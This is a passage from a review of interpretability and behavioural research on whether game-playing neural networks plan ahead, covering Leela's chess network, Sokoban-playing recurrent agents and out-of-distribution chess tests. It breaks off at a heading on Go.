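Jenner and colleagues could study only puzzles the network solved, because they needed to know which line to look for. When the network fails, it may represent one of many wrong lines. Their results therefore couldn't show whether the network also looks ahead when it makes a mistake.

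The filter also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece that just moved there. When the two squares differed, most effects were much weaker, and cutting the link from the third move to the first in L12H12 had less effect than cutting all the head's other weights. Part of the mechanism may therefore be specific to sacrifices. How often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions is unknown.

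### Longer lines and other patterns

Cruz examined the same network but classified the puzzles more finely, numbering each puzzle's target squares in the order they first appear. In a 112 puzzle, the opponent captures on the first move's square and the player then moves elsewhere. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves go to different squares. L12H12 was the most important head in 112 puzzles, but no single head stood out in 123 puzzles. Another head, L12H17, seemed to carry information from later moves to the first when the line didn't end in checkmate, while L12H12 mattered most when it did.

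The fifth move, which is the player's third turn, also affected the first in many puzzles. The effect was strong in the pattern 11223, where the opponent captures the piece the player has just moved, does so again on the next turn, and the player then moves to a new square. It was barely visible in 11233, where the fifth move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to. L12H12 reacted to the same patterns whether they occurred in moves one to three or three to five, which suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at different distances instead of learning a separate one for each.

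Cruz used about 2,200 longer puzzles to test for the seventh move, which is the player's fourth turn. A probe predicted that move's target square with low accuracy, though it did better than a probe on a random network. "Seven moves ahead" therefore refers to a weak trace of that move in the network.

The opponent's replies are harder to find in the network. Neither study detected a substantial direct effect from patching a reply's square when that square differed from those of the player's moves, although Cruz could partly decode the replies with probes. This gap matters because whether a line works depends on the opponent's best answer. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to need much computation.

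Cruz also tested whether the network represents more than one line. He collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each with a probability of around one half and its own follow-up. Patching the target square of the follow-up in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. This indicates that both lines influence the output, but it doesn't show that the network compares them. The probabilities must add up to 1, so anything that lowers one move's score makes the other more likely, even if the network scores the two separately.

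### Separate features for separate moves

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined how BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network, scores different moves. They trained replacements for its layers that approximate the same computation with many *features*, only a few of which are active on any one square. Many features have a recognisable meaning. For example, one responds to the player's own pawns, and another to squares that an opponent's rook defends along a rank.

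They then removed features one at a time and recorded which removals changed the probability of a particular move. The 100 most influential features for each of the network's two most probable moves overlapped by 7% on average, or about 13 shared features. When one move was clearly more probable than the other, the overlap was below 2%. In these positions, removing a feature had a large effect on later features for the same move and almost none on those for the other.

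BT4 therefore appears to compute the scores of its top moves largely in parallel, with little exchange between them. This fits equally well with evaluating each line separately or applying a separate set of rules of thumb to each move. Lin and colleagues report one example that reproduces the look-ahead found by Jenner and colleagues and traces more of its steps, but the overlap measurements don't depend on whether a feature concerns the future.

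The main case study is a position in which BT4 makes a mistake. White can mate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, because a bishop on d3 protects the queen there. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Some of the features behind the mating move make chess sense. When the researchers copied the feature for the black rook's defence onto h7, as if the rook protected that pawn, the mating move's probability fell to 9.3%.

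The mistake seems to come from elsewhere on the board. Removing the feature for White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, raised the probability of the mating move to 90.6%, and removing the pawn itself raised it to 91.7%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the network overvaluing defence, through features for the queen's protection and for threats along the file in front of the king. The two intermediate steps they tested changed the probabilities of individual moves by less than four percentage points, so most of the increase remains unexplained. Thousands of positions in the older network show a similar conflict between an attacking solution and a safer move.

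### The logit lens

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found these positions by reading a choice of move from every layer of the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. This method, the *logit lens*, comes from language-model research. Each layer adds its output to the numbers it receives and passes the sum on. To see what the network would play after layer 8, for example, the researchers set the outputs of all later layers to zero and fed the result to the usual policy output. Each layer in this network also rescales its sum, so they kept the rescaling steps of the skipped layers to give the policy output numbers in the range it had processed in training.

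The readings make sense as chess moves. In one puzzle, the solution is a knight sacrifice on g3 followed by mate. The early layers mostly favour captures. The sacrifice ranks first after layer 6 with 27%, but ranks below a queen check after layer 9 and below a quiet rook move after layer 12. It returns to first place after layer 13 with 49% and ends at 88%.

Playing strength also rises through the network, though not evenly:

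| Move choice read after | Elo when playing the top move |
|---|---|
| Input, before the first layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Final layer | 2,268 |

Layer numbers start at 0, so the final layer is layer 14. Most of the gain after layer 5 comes in the last few layers, where Jenner and colleagues had found the link from the third move to the first. However, the lens may underrate the middle layers, because training never required their activations to be usable directly by the policy output. They may contain information that the lens can't turn into a move.

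### Forgotten puzzles

In some puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call *forgotten puzzles*, the network ranks the correct move first after a middle layer but not in the final output. Using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles. They also required the full network to give each later move of the solution a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so the network can complete the winning line if the first move is played for it.

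The solution involves a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles and begins with a check in 77%. In 68% of the forgotten puzzles, the network instead chooses a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. Nearly half of the puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

Reading all the layers gives each puzzle many chances for a middle layer to pick the right move by luck, but two findings count against luck as the general explanation. First, in 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution still ranks first just before the last step of the final layer. Second, the tests for look-ahead give much the same results as in solved puzzles. Patching the third move's target square has an unusually large effect. Cutting the single link in L12H12 lowers the log odds of the solution by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe finds the third move with up to 79%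 accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

These averages don't establish that look-ahead produced the solution in every case. Sandmann and colleagues examined 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the solution was still in first place after layer 13. Cutting the link in L12H12 removed the solution from first place in 30% of these puzzles, while cutting all the head's other weights did so in 10%. Also cutting the corresponding link in a second head raised the share from 30% to 44%. In the remaining puzzles, information about the third move may reach the first by another route, or the solution may rank first for other reasons.

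### What the value output registers

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output rates the position after the correct move as better than the position after the move the network chose. These ratings come from extra runs in which the network receives the position with the move already made, so they don't show that the network had identified the correct move when it chose another.

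At the puzzle position itself, the value output doesn't reflect the win, giving an average winning chance of 22% and a losing chance of 36%. After the correct move, the winning chance is 76%, so the policy and value agree in that run, which is the one that matters. The 22% estimate is also wrong by the standard of the value output's own training, because two searching players would nearly always find the solution.

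This partly explains why evaluating every legal move raised Leela's puzzle score in the tests by Ruoss and colleagues. One of the extra runs starts from the position after the sacrifice, so the network no longer has to find that move.

### Steering against safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe moves. To measure this, they used evaluation terms from Stockfish 8, an older version in which people had written formulas for concepts such as king safety and threats. For a concept $c$, a position $s$ and the position $s_m$ that follows move $m$, they calculated

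$$\Delta c=\sum_m \pi(m)\,\big[c(s_m)-c(s)\big]$$

where $\pi(m)$ is the probability of the move according to the layer in question. This is the average change in the concept when that layer picks the moves. In 10,000 positions from computer games, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. They gave less weight to moves that create threats or expose the opponent's king.

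A correlation of this kind might be unrelated to the forgotten puzzles, so the researchers tested it with *activation steering*. They calculated which change in the activations would most increase the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations of all 64 squares in the opposite direction after layer 13. They derived the direction from ordinary games and chose its strength on a general set of 10,000 puzzles. The same change made the network solve 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles outside that set.

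In the general set, steering added 519 solved puzzles and lost 129, raising the success rate from 88.6% to 92.5%. Random directions of comparable size had much less effect. Steering in layer 2 worked almost as well and barely changed the probability of the solution in the middle layers. About three quarters of the gain appeared only in the final layer, as one would expect if steering weakens a late preference for safety instead of helping the network find the solution.

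Steering explains the forgotten puzzles less well than the size of its effect suggests. Almost all their solutions begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a general push towards aggressive moves would solve many of them regardless of why the network originally got them wrong. Steering also solved 34% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier answer to restore. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their concepts merely stand for certain types of move. Concepts that separate those types well tend to steer better, but the ones for threats and the opponent's king steer better than this relation predicts. A preference for safety is therefore a probable cause of many overrides, though how the final layer implements it is unknown.

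Such a preference may help in whole games. Most sacrifices lose, and the network trained only on puzzle solutions played whole games much worse even as its puzzle score rose.

### Rerunning the training search

The visit shares that the network learned to match could in principle favour the wrong move. Suppose that the prior gives the solution 0.16, the network's median for forgotten puzzles, and a safe alternative 0.84. Let $\lambda$, the weight of the penalty for departing from the prior, be 0.065, a plausible value for a search of this length. If the solution's action value is only 0.05 higher than the alternative's, the formula derived earlier gives the solution a target of 0.33, so a network that ranks the safe move first agrees with its training target. If the solution's value is 0.8 higher, its target is 0.93, and ranking the safe move first is an error even by that target.

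Sandmann and colleagues settled the question by running the search that had produced the network's training data, with its original settings, on every forgotten puzzle. It typically stopped after about 860 visits. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move, which received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. The error therefore lies in the network, not in its training target. The search can correct the prior because the value output is high as soon as the search reaches the position after the sacrifice.

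The same experiment indicates why training would produce a final layer that makes these mistakes. In 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, the moves read after layer 13 are closer to the search's target than the final output is. This is true of only 7.3% of solved puzzles, where the final layer roughly halves the average cross-entropy. Training reduces the average loss over the positions that occur in self-play, and the forgotten puzzles probably never occurred there. Training can therefore produce a layer that usually helps but does harm in rare positions.

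Sandmann and colleagues also ran the complete engine with different amounts of search. They compared the normal network with a version that takes its move probabilities from layer 13 and its values from the full network. The table gives the share of puzzles in which the engine played the correct first move:

| Nodes searched | Forgotten, final layer | Forgotten, layer 13 | Solved, final layer | Solved, layer 13 |
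|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% | 100% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | over 99.99% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 100% | 99.97% |

The first row follows from how the researchers selected the puzzles. With eight nodes, the engine finds more than half of the forgotten solutions, and with 800 it finds nearly all of them. So in these positions, a short search corrects most of the mistakes the engine would play if it relied on a single forward pass.

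### Look-ahead without proof of search

In difficult puzzles with one forced line, especially those with sacrifices, information tied to a later move changes the network's choice of first move. The patching and link-cutting experiments show that this effect is causal, and the probe identifies the later move. Together, these results are good evidence for look-ahead, at least in such positions. But a network that had learned to recognise whole multi-move patterns might produce much of the same evidence, and Cruz acknowledges that his experiments can't rule this out.

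Internal search would also require the network to evaluate several lines and choose between them. Any policy network chooses the move with the highest score, so evidence of search has to come from how the network computes the scores. Cruz's puzzles with two good moves suggest that the network can represent two lines, and Lin and colleagues' features suggest that it scores moves separately. Neither result shows that a move's score depends on an evaluation of the position at the end of its line. Most of the other experiments examined only the correct line, so they could not detect any lines that the network had evaluated and rejected.

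The forgotten puzzles provide some evidence against a thorough search inside the network. A program that tried each legal move, evaluated the resulting position with the network's value output and picked the best move would rank the solution above the network's actual choice in 97% of them. The forward pass doesn't match this one-move search in those positions. It might still carry out a cruder one, since any evaluation inside the network has to fit into a few layers, whereas the program can use all 15 for every move.

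A direct test would start with a position in which the network rejects a promising move because of a reply several moves later. Researchers would change only the activations that represent the outcome of that line. If the network searches, it should now play the move it had rejected.

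## Interpretability: plans in networks trained without a search to copy

Leela's network learned from the output of a search, so its look-ahead might depend on that training. Networks that learned only from reward show whether look-ahead can develop without a search to copy. Researchers have studied this question most closely in Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target.

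The player can push a box but not pull it. A box pushed into a corner therefore stays there, and the level is lost unless the corner is a target. A box against a straight wall can only slide along it. A player who pushes each box to the nearest target can ruin a level within a few moves and not notice until much later. The levels in the studies below have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8×8 squares.

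### The DRC network and thinking time

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on Sokoban by *model-free* reinforcement learning, in which the agent has no explicit model of the game for simulating moves. The network received 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box pushed onto a target. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. Training made an action more likely if it led to more reward than the network's value output had predicted. The policy output determines the moves, and the value output is used only during training, as the prediction in this comparison.

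The team had earlier built the structure of a tree search into MCTSnets. They then used general-purpose parts in a design called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Its memory is laid out like the board, with a list of numbers for each square. Each layer updates a square's list from the lists of that square and its neighbours, using the same weights for every square. The main version, DRC(3,3), has three such layers and runs them three times before every move. Each run is called a *tick*, so there are nine layer updates in sequence per move. The memory carries over from one move to the next, so a computation can continue across many moves.

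After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. A ResNet, a deep network without memory, solved 96%. I2A, which has a built-in component for simulating future moves, solved 84%. Explicit search still did better on the hardest levels. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% of them and a larger DRC solved 80%, although the search took 10 hours and the larger network took less than 48 minutes.

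Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone. Two of the three signs they looked for were generalisation to new situations and learning from little data. On levels with seven boxes, DRC(3,3) lost only 3.5% of its performance, compared with a reported 34% for I2A. With 10,000 training levels, DRC(3,3) had a success rate 6.5% lower on new levels than on the training levels, while a smaller DRC had a gap of 33.5%.

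The remaining sign was that the agent benefited from extra thinking time. The researchers forced it to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so the network ran more ticks on an unchanged board. This improved results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was not laid out like the board, did not improve. The thinking-time result is the most informative of the three because only the amount of computation changes. It could still have a simpler explanation, since information takes several layers to spread across the board and the network may just need time to take in the whole level.

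Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and examined how it used the extra time. When the agent lacked the six extra steps it needed to solve a level, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. The extra time therefore seems to prevent greedy mistakes.

Even when it isn't forced to wait, the agent sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most of the 13,702 loops recorded on medium levels began within the first five steps. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about 75% of these early loops. When the researchers trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, standing still replaced many of the loops. Both results suggest that the agent usually walks in loops to get more computation before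 it commits to a push.

### What probes read from each square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use a stricter standard for planning than behaviour alone. They say an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained two kinds of probe on a DRC(3,3) network. For any square, one predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the other predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Both can also predict "never". If a box has to go two squares right and then up, a perfect box probe outputs "right" for the first two squares of the route and "up" for the third.

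Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square, and it did far better than a probe given the board itself. Adding the numbers from the eight neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network stores a square's predicted future at that square.

The probes' answers across the whole board usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes grow from tick to tick, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. In some levels, a direct but impossible route appeared first, and a longer, possible one then replaced it. These were selected examples, but the researchers also made the agent wait for five steps in 1,000 levels. Over the 15 extra ticks, the probes predicted its later behaviour increasingly well, as one would expect if the network was still computing its plan.

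The plans can reach far ahead. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, a similar probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

### Writing a different plan into the network

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same goal. The agent normally takes the short one. A probe detects an answer $k$, such as "right" or "never", by comparing a square's activations $g_{x,y}$ with a list of weights $w_k$. The researchers wrote that answer into the network by adding the same list to the activations:

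$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

They wrote "never" on squares along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random lists of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's route changed | With random lists | Box's route changed | With random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
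| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success rates of the random lists varied widely but were much lower on average. In the examples shown, the plan that the probes read from the rest of the board also switched to the long route. The agent therefore seems to have formed a new plan around the edit. However, the researchers repeated the "never" edits at every step and had designed the levels so that a single choice decided the route.

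Taufeeque and colleagues used standard difficult levels instead and found weaker effects. Their edit raised the probe's score for a chosen direction to a fixed level while changing the activations as little as possible. It changed a box's direction as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously trapping the box. The agent tended not to follow edits that would trap a box. It may have recognised the trap, or the unedited activations on other squares may have conflicted with the edit.

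Edits to the agent's own direction worked in only 7.1% of cases. A likely reason is that while the agent is pushing a box, the box's path determines where the agent goes, so the agent's path matters separately only when it is walking between boxes.

### Channels that store paths

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked for the mechanism that builds these plans. They studied the same network as in 2024, which has 32 *channels* in each of its three layers. A channel holds one number for every square, so it can be read as a map of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found 20 that each track box pushes in one direction, 10 that do the same for the agent's steps, and 29 that combine several directions. In a "box right" channel, which can be read without a probe, a high activation on a square means that the agent will push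 a box right from there.

The researchers call these 59 channels *path channels*. Most of the other 37 represent the positions of objects or the next move, or have no role the researchers could identify. To test the classification, they erased what selected channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

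Some path channels mainly cover the next ten moves or so, and others cover later ones. When two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first has happened, and a short-term channel then takes over.

### How a path grows, retreats and wins

The network builds paths with its *kernels*, small tables of weights that set how strongly a square's activation affects the squares around it. In a corridor with a box in column 2 and a target in column 6, kernels that read the board start a path in the "box right" channel at the box. They start another in column 5, because a box pushed right from there lands on the target.

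Other kernels extend both ends. A box pushed right from column 2 arrives in column 3, so the forward kernel passes activation from column 2 to column 3. The backward kernel passes it from column 5 to column 4, because a push from column 4 brings the box to column 5. The two parts meet to form a complete route. These weights contain part of a *transition model*, a description of how each action changes the situation, although training supplied only boards and rewards.

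A second set of extension kernels lets paths turn by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. These kernels are weaker than those for straight lines, so a path tends to continue straight until something blocks it.

The network produces negative activation at walls and other places where a path should stop. The extension kernels also spread this negative activation back along a path that has hit a wall, erasing the path step by step. In one large level, a path growing backwards from the target went straight on at a junction, turned at a wall and ran into another wall. The negative activation weakened this branch, which let another branch grow from the junction and connect to the box.

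Taufeeque and colleagues then made the negative activations near the second wall positive. The failed branch survived, and the network's plan ran through the wall. This is close to the test still missing for chess, because the researchers changed only the signal that a line fails, and the network stopped rejecting that line. They repeated the intervention in several hundred levels at moments when part of a path was fading next to a negative square. It stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. Negative activation has other uses in short-term channels, which probably explains the lower figure.

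The network also has to choose between competing routes. On any one square, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another and each tends to reinforce itself, so the strongest suppresses the rest. This pattern is known as *winner-takes-all*. In a test level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down. Both routes were visible at first. The route that began with down had a slight advantage because the channel for down reinforces itself more strongly, and the other route disappeared within about two steps. When the researchers set the inhibiting weights to zero, both routes remained active.

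Finally, the agent's path channels copy the box routes, shifted to the squares where the agent has to stand, and find walking routes between boxes. Another group of channels picks out the step from the agent's current square, which becomes the next move.

### Comparison with a textbook search

The mechanism has counterparts to the main parts of a search such as $A^*$, the shortest-path algorithm that Searchformer learned from:

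| Part of the search | $A^*$ | DRC(3,3) |
|---|---|---|
| What it explores | Complete board positions | Routes of individual boxes, drawn on shared maps |
| Generating candidates | Lists the positions that legal moves lead to | Extends many path segments at once, from both ends |
| Evaluation | Cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost | Strength of activation, with negative values at obstacles |
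| Choice | The path with the lowest total cost | The strongest direction on a square suppresses the others |

In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by generating several plans and picking the one with the highest predicted value. They could not find a value for each plan with a probe, and the amount of thinking time that helped in a level did not correspond to the number of positions $A^*$ had to examine there. The later findings fit with this. Pieces of paths compete square by square, so the network seems to have no list of complete plans with a score for each.

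The activations resemble action values in some ways. They are high for pushes that lead to a target, and information that a path ends badly spreads back to its start. But they leave out the penalty of 0.1 points that this network received for each step, which would make true action values lower for longer routes. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares by writing both routes into the network's memory, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer route, which loses about 0.6 points more. When three squares were missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter.

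The network therefore favours the route that connects first and most strongly. In normal play this is usually the shorter one, because paths grow only a few squares at a time. The preference for short routes comes from how soon they connect, and no number in the path channels represents a route's length.

By the definitions used so far, this is a limited kind of internal search. The network generates alternative routes, rejects those that run into obstacles and selects the strongest of the rest, which usually but not always has the highest reward. It mostly evaluates whether a route works. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself optimises for a goal. That claim depends on whether path strength counts as a goal, which the mechanism alone doesn't determine.

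The agent sometimes interrupts work on one box to move another, which saves steps, but the researchers don't know how it decides when to switch. Moving an obstacle or the agent slightly can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

One successful prediction still supports the account. On boards much larger than those in training, activation fades along a path before its ends can meet, and the researchers predicted that stronger kernels would fix this. They had already replaced the network's output layers, which accept only one board size, with a small probe. With its original kernels, the network solved winding corridor levels up to 15×15 squares. Multiplying the kernels that update its memory by 1.2 extended this to 25×25 without retraining.

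### Other trained networks

Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRC(3,3) networks from different random starting points. In each, an automatic method identified between 21 and 28 channels for box movements and 6 to 8 for the agent. All had similar extension kernels, and most showed the winner-takes-all pattern. The detailed interventions, such as the one at the wall, were done only on the original network. In that network, the winner-takes-all pattern appeared early, after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps.

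There is less evidence from other designs. A DRC with a single layer and a single tick per move also has plans that improve with thinking time, but they are less accurate over long distances. The 2024 study found a plan that affects behaviour in a ResNet, but could not reproduce most of its other results in that network. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a ResNet and in a DRC that plays a small version of *Pac-Man*. No one has traced the weights of any of these networks in comparable detail.

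In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to survive in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96×96 squares with food, water and predators. The agent sees only a small area at a time. It first explores in widening loops and later returns directly to places where it has found food, favouring those where it saw more food and met fewer predators. This behaviour requires memory and a trade-off between several needs, but an agent could learn to favour promising places without working out what would happen on the way.

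Simmons-Edler and colleagues could also predict an agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead from its activations when they had trained its network to report its current position as well as to earn reward. When they trained the network only to earn reward, the predictions were no better than chance. Even the successful predictions don't show that the agent uses this information to choose a route.

### One puzzle and one architecture

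The Sokoban results show that a network can develop plans that guide its behaviour from reward alone. They give little idea of how often this happens, because the DRC and Sokoban suit each other unusually well. The DRC applies the same weights to every square, which fits a game where a push to the right has the same effect everywhere on the board. Its memory consists of maps, so it can store a plan for a box as a line on a map. It can also continue a half-finished plan on the next move.

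A network like Leela's has none of these advantages in chess. Two players with opposite aims take turns, and a route that works against one reply may fail against another, so a plan can't be drawn as a single path that stays valid throughout. Extending path segments from both ends also requires a known end point. Sokoban marks its targets on the board, while a chess player usually has to discover which final position to aim for.

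## Behavioural tests: positions unlike the training games

Researchers have examined few networks as closely as Leela's and the DRC, but they can test any network from the outside by giving it positions unlike those it trained on. A general search procedure should still work on such positions, because it needs only the rules and a way to judge the positions it reaches, whereas stored patterns should fail when none of them fits.

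### A pattern that spans several moves

When Jenner and colleagues presented their look-ahead results on the forum LessWrong in 2024, a pseudonymous critic objected that Leela's network might only have learned *multi-move patterns*. In the puzzle described earlier, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it and a rook mates on h4. A network could learn that the knight move is often good when the black king is on h8, a white piece covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. With more training it could learn exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can move back to h6 and block the check. Such a network would also need information about h4, so the patching experiments would give similar results.

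The difference should appear in an unfamiliar position. Suppose no training position contained a piece that could block this mate. A network that works through the line would reach the position after the rook move and find the bishop's reply, using what it had learned about bishops elsewhere. A network that relies on the pattern would still sacrifice the knight.

Jenner replied that there is a continuum between the two. After training on a bishop that blocks a mate on h4, a network might handle only that square, or every mate along the h-file, or every rook mate, or even a rook that traps a queen. The more widely a pattern applies, the harder it is to distinguish from a search. Jenner guessed that Leela's network was somewhere in the middle, mainly because some of its attention heads seem to have the same function in many different positions.

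A search inside a network would also rely on learned parts, one to pick out moves worth considering and one to evaluate the position at the end of each line. Either can go wrong in an unfamiliar position, even if the procedure that combines them is general.

### Composed chess problems

The critic then tested Leela's network on composed problems, whose positions are invented rather than taken from games. They often look nothing like normal play, and composers try to make the first move hard to guess. The critic collected 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, a German association for chess composition, and used Stockfish to confirm 54,424 of them under the normal rules. In many of these, White is winning easily and the difficulty is finding the fastest mate, which Leela's training never rewarded. The test therefore used only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move. Of these,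 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves.

The network found the first move in just over half of the problems, far more than by guessing. But other results didn't look like calculation. It solved deeper mates more often than shallow ones. Its predicted chance of winning averaged about 40% on the mates it solved, whatever their depth, and about 30% on those it missed, although White wins in all of them. A player who had seen the mate would be almost certain of winning. When White was far behind in material, this prediction dropped to about zero, even in problems where the network chose the right move.

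The critic concluded that the network mostly recognises multi-move patterns and that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of its strength, but accepted that the results would also fit a mixture in which look-ahead occasionally helps.

The low winning chances are weaker evidence against look-ahead than they seem, because they come from a different output than the move probabilities. The value output learned from the results of games, where a player far behind in material nearly always loses, so it could still predict a loss even if the policy output used information about a later move. The low predictions are evidence against look-ahead that informs both outputs, but not against look-ahead that affects only the choice of move.

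Jenner objected that the problems may be too hard to reveal look-ahead. The network might often get the first move right because it is a natural move, without computing anything about why it works. Jenner and colleagues had tried to exclude such cases by discarding puzzles that a much weaker network could solve. The critic had considered the same filter, but expected others to object that it selects the positions that networks are bad at.

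The critic and Jenner disagreed less than it first appeared. The critic mainly argued against search, in the sense of going through possible outcomes, which Jenner and colleagues had not claimed to find. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. They also struggled to find an experiment whose result they would predict differently. The critic suggested retraining the network on *helpmates*, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate, since a general look-ahead mechanism should carry over to them. Jenner expected this to be faster than training a new network, but mostly for reasons closer to pattern recognition.

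Accuracy rose with the length of the problem here, whereas Chessformer's accuracy on Lichess mates fell as the mates got longer. The networks differ, and the Lichess test required the whole solution while this one counted only the first move, but the difference in positions probably matters more. A longer mate from a real game mainly adds moves to work out. In a composed problem, length also affects what kind of first move the composer chooses. The critic suggested that a composer with only two moves to work with has to put the surprise into the first one, while a longer problem leaves room for it later. If so, the first moves of short problems are harder to guess, and the trend is weak evidence of how far ahead the network looks.

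### Unfamiliar boards and chess variants

Nobody can be sure which of the composed positions resembled positions in Leela's training games. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, avoided this problem by training their own network, a transformer with 270 million parameters, to predict Stockfish's best move in positions that Ruoss and colleagues had collected. Before training, they removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than normal, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions arise only when pawns promote, and they made up about half a percent of the data. The researchers also let the network output illegal moves, so they could test whether it had learned the rules.

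| Test positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's top move |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the removed types | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
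| 2–4 rooks and 3–15 knights against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network still followed the rules of chess well in the unfamiliar puzzles. Its only illegal moves were four attempts to move a *pinned* piece, one that has to stay where it is because it shields the king. Since 342 puzzles had a pinned piece on the board, the network usually followed this rule too. A knight moves the same way whether there are two on the board or ten, and the network could evidently apply such knowledge to new combinations of pieces. But choosing a legal move takes very little look-ahead, so we can't infer from this result whether the network calculates.

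The last column is harder to interpret because, outside puzzles, most positions may have several moves that are about equally good, so disagreement with Stockfish isn't necessarily a mistake. This applies especially to the boards full of rooks and knights, where White has an enormous advantage. Still, on those boards the network's move was among Stockfish's top ten only 13.8% of the time. Puzzles have one clearly best move at each step, and the share the network solved from start to finish fell only from 58.8% to 54.7% on the unfamiliar boards.

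The loss is clearer in whole games. The researchers entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. In standard chess, it finished 115 rating points above the version at skill level 2. In Chess960, which shuffles the back-rank pieces but keeps the same aim, it finished 124 points below that version. Stockfish searches the same way in both games, so the swing of roughly 240 points suggests that much of the network's strength depended on familiar positions.

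On Lichess, by contrast, the network had almost the same rating in the two games, 1,550 and 1,571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on patterns and memorised openings, so they too lose strength when the pieces start on different squares.

The network did worst at Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. It finished behind all five versions of an engine adapted to such variants, winning 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black. As Black, it couldn't aim for checkmate as it had in training, because White had no king. Captures are often good in standard chess, and a habit of making them would win some games of Horde even if the network hadn't adjusted to the new aim.

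This network is only modestly strong even in standard chess, so stronger networks may not fail in the same way. It would be useful to repeat the Chess960 test with an external search added to the same network. If the network lost as much strength with the search as without it, the likely cause would be its evaluations rather than a lack of look-ahead.

### Ladders in Go

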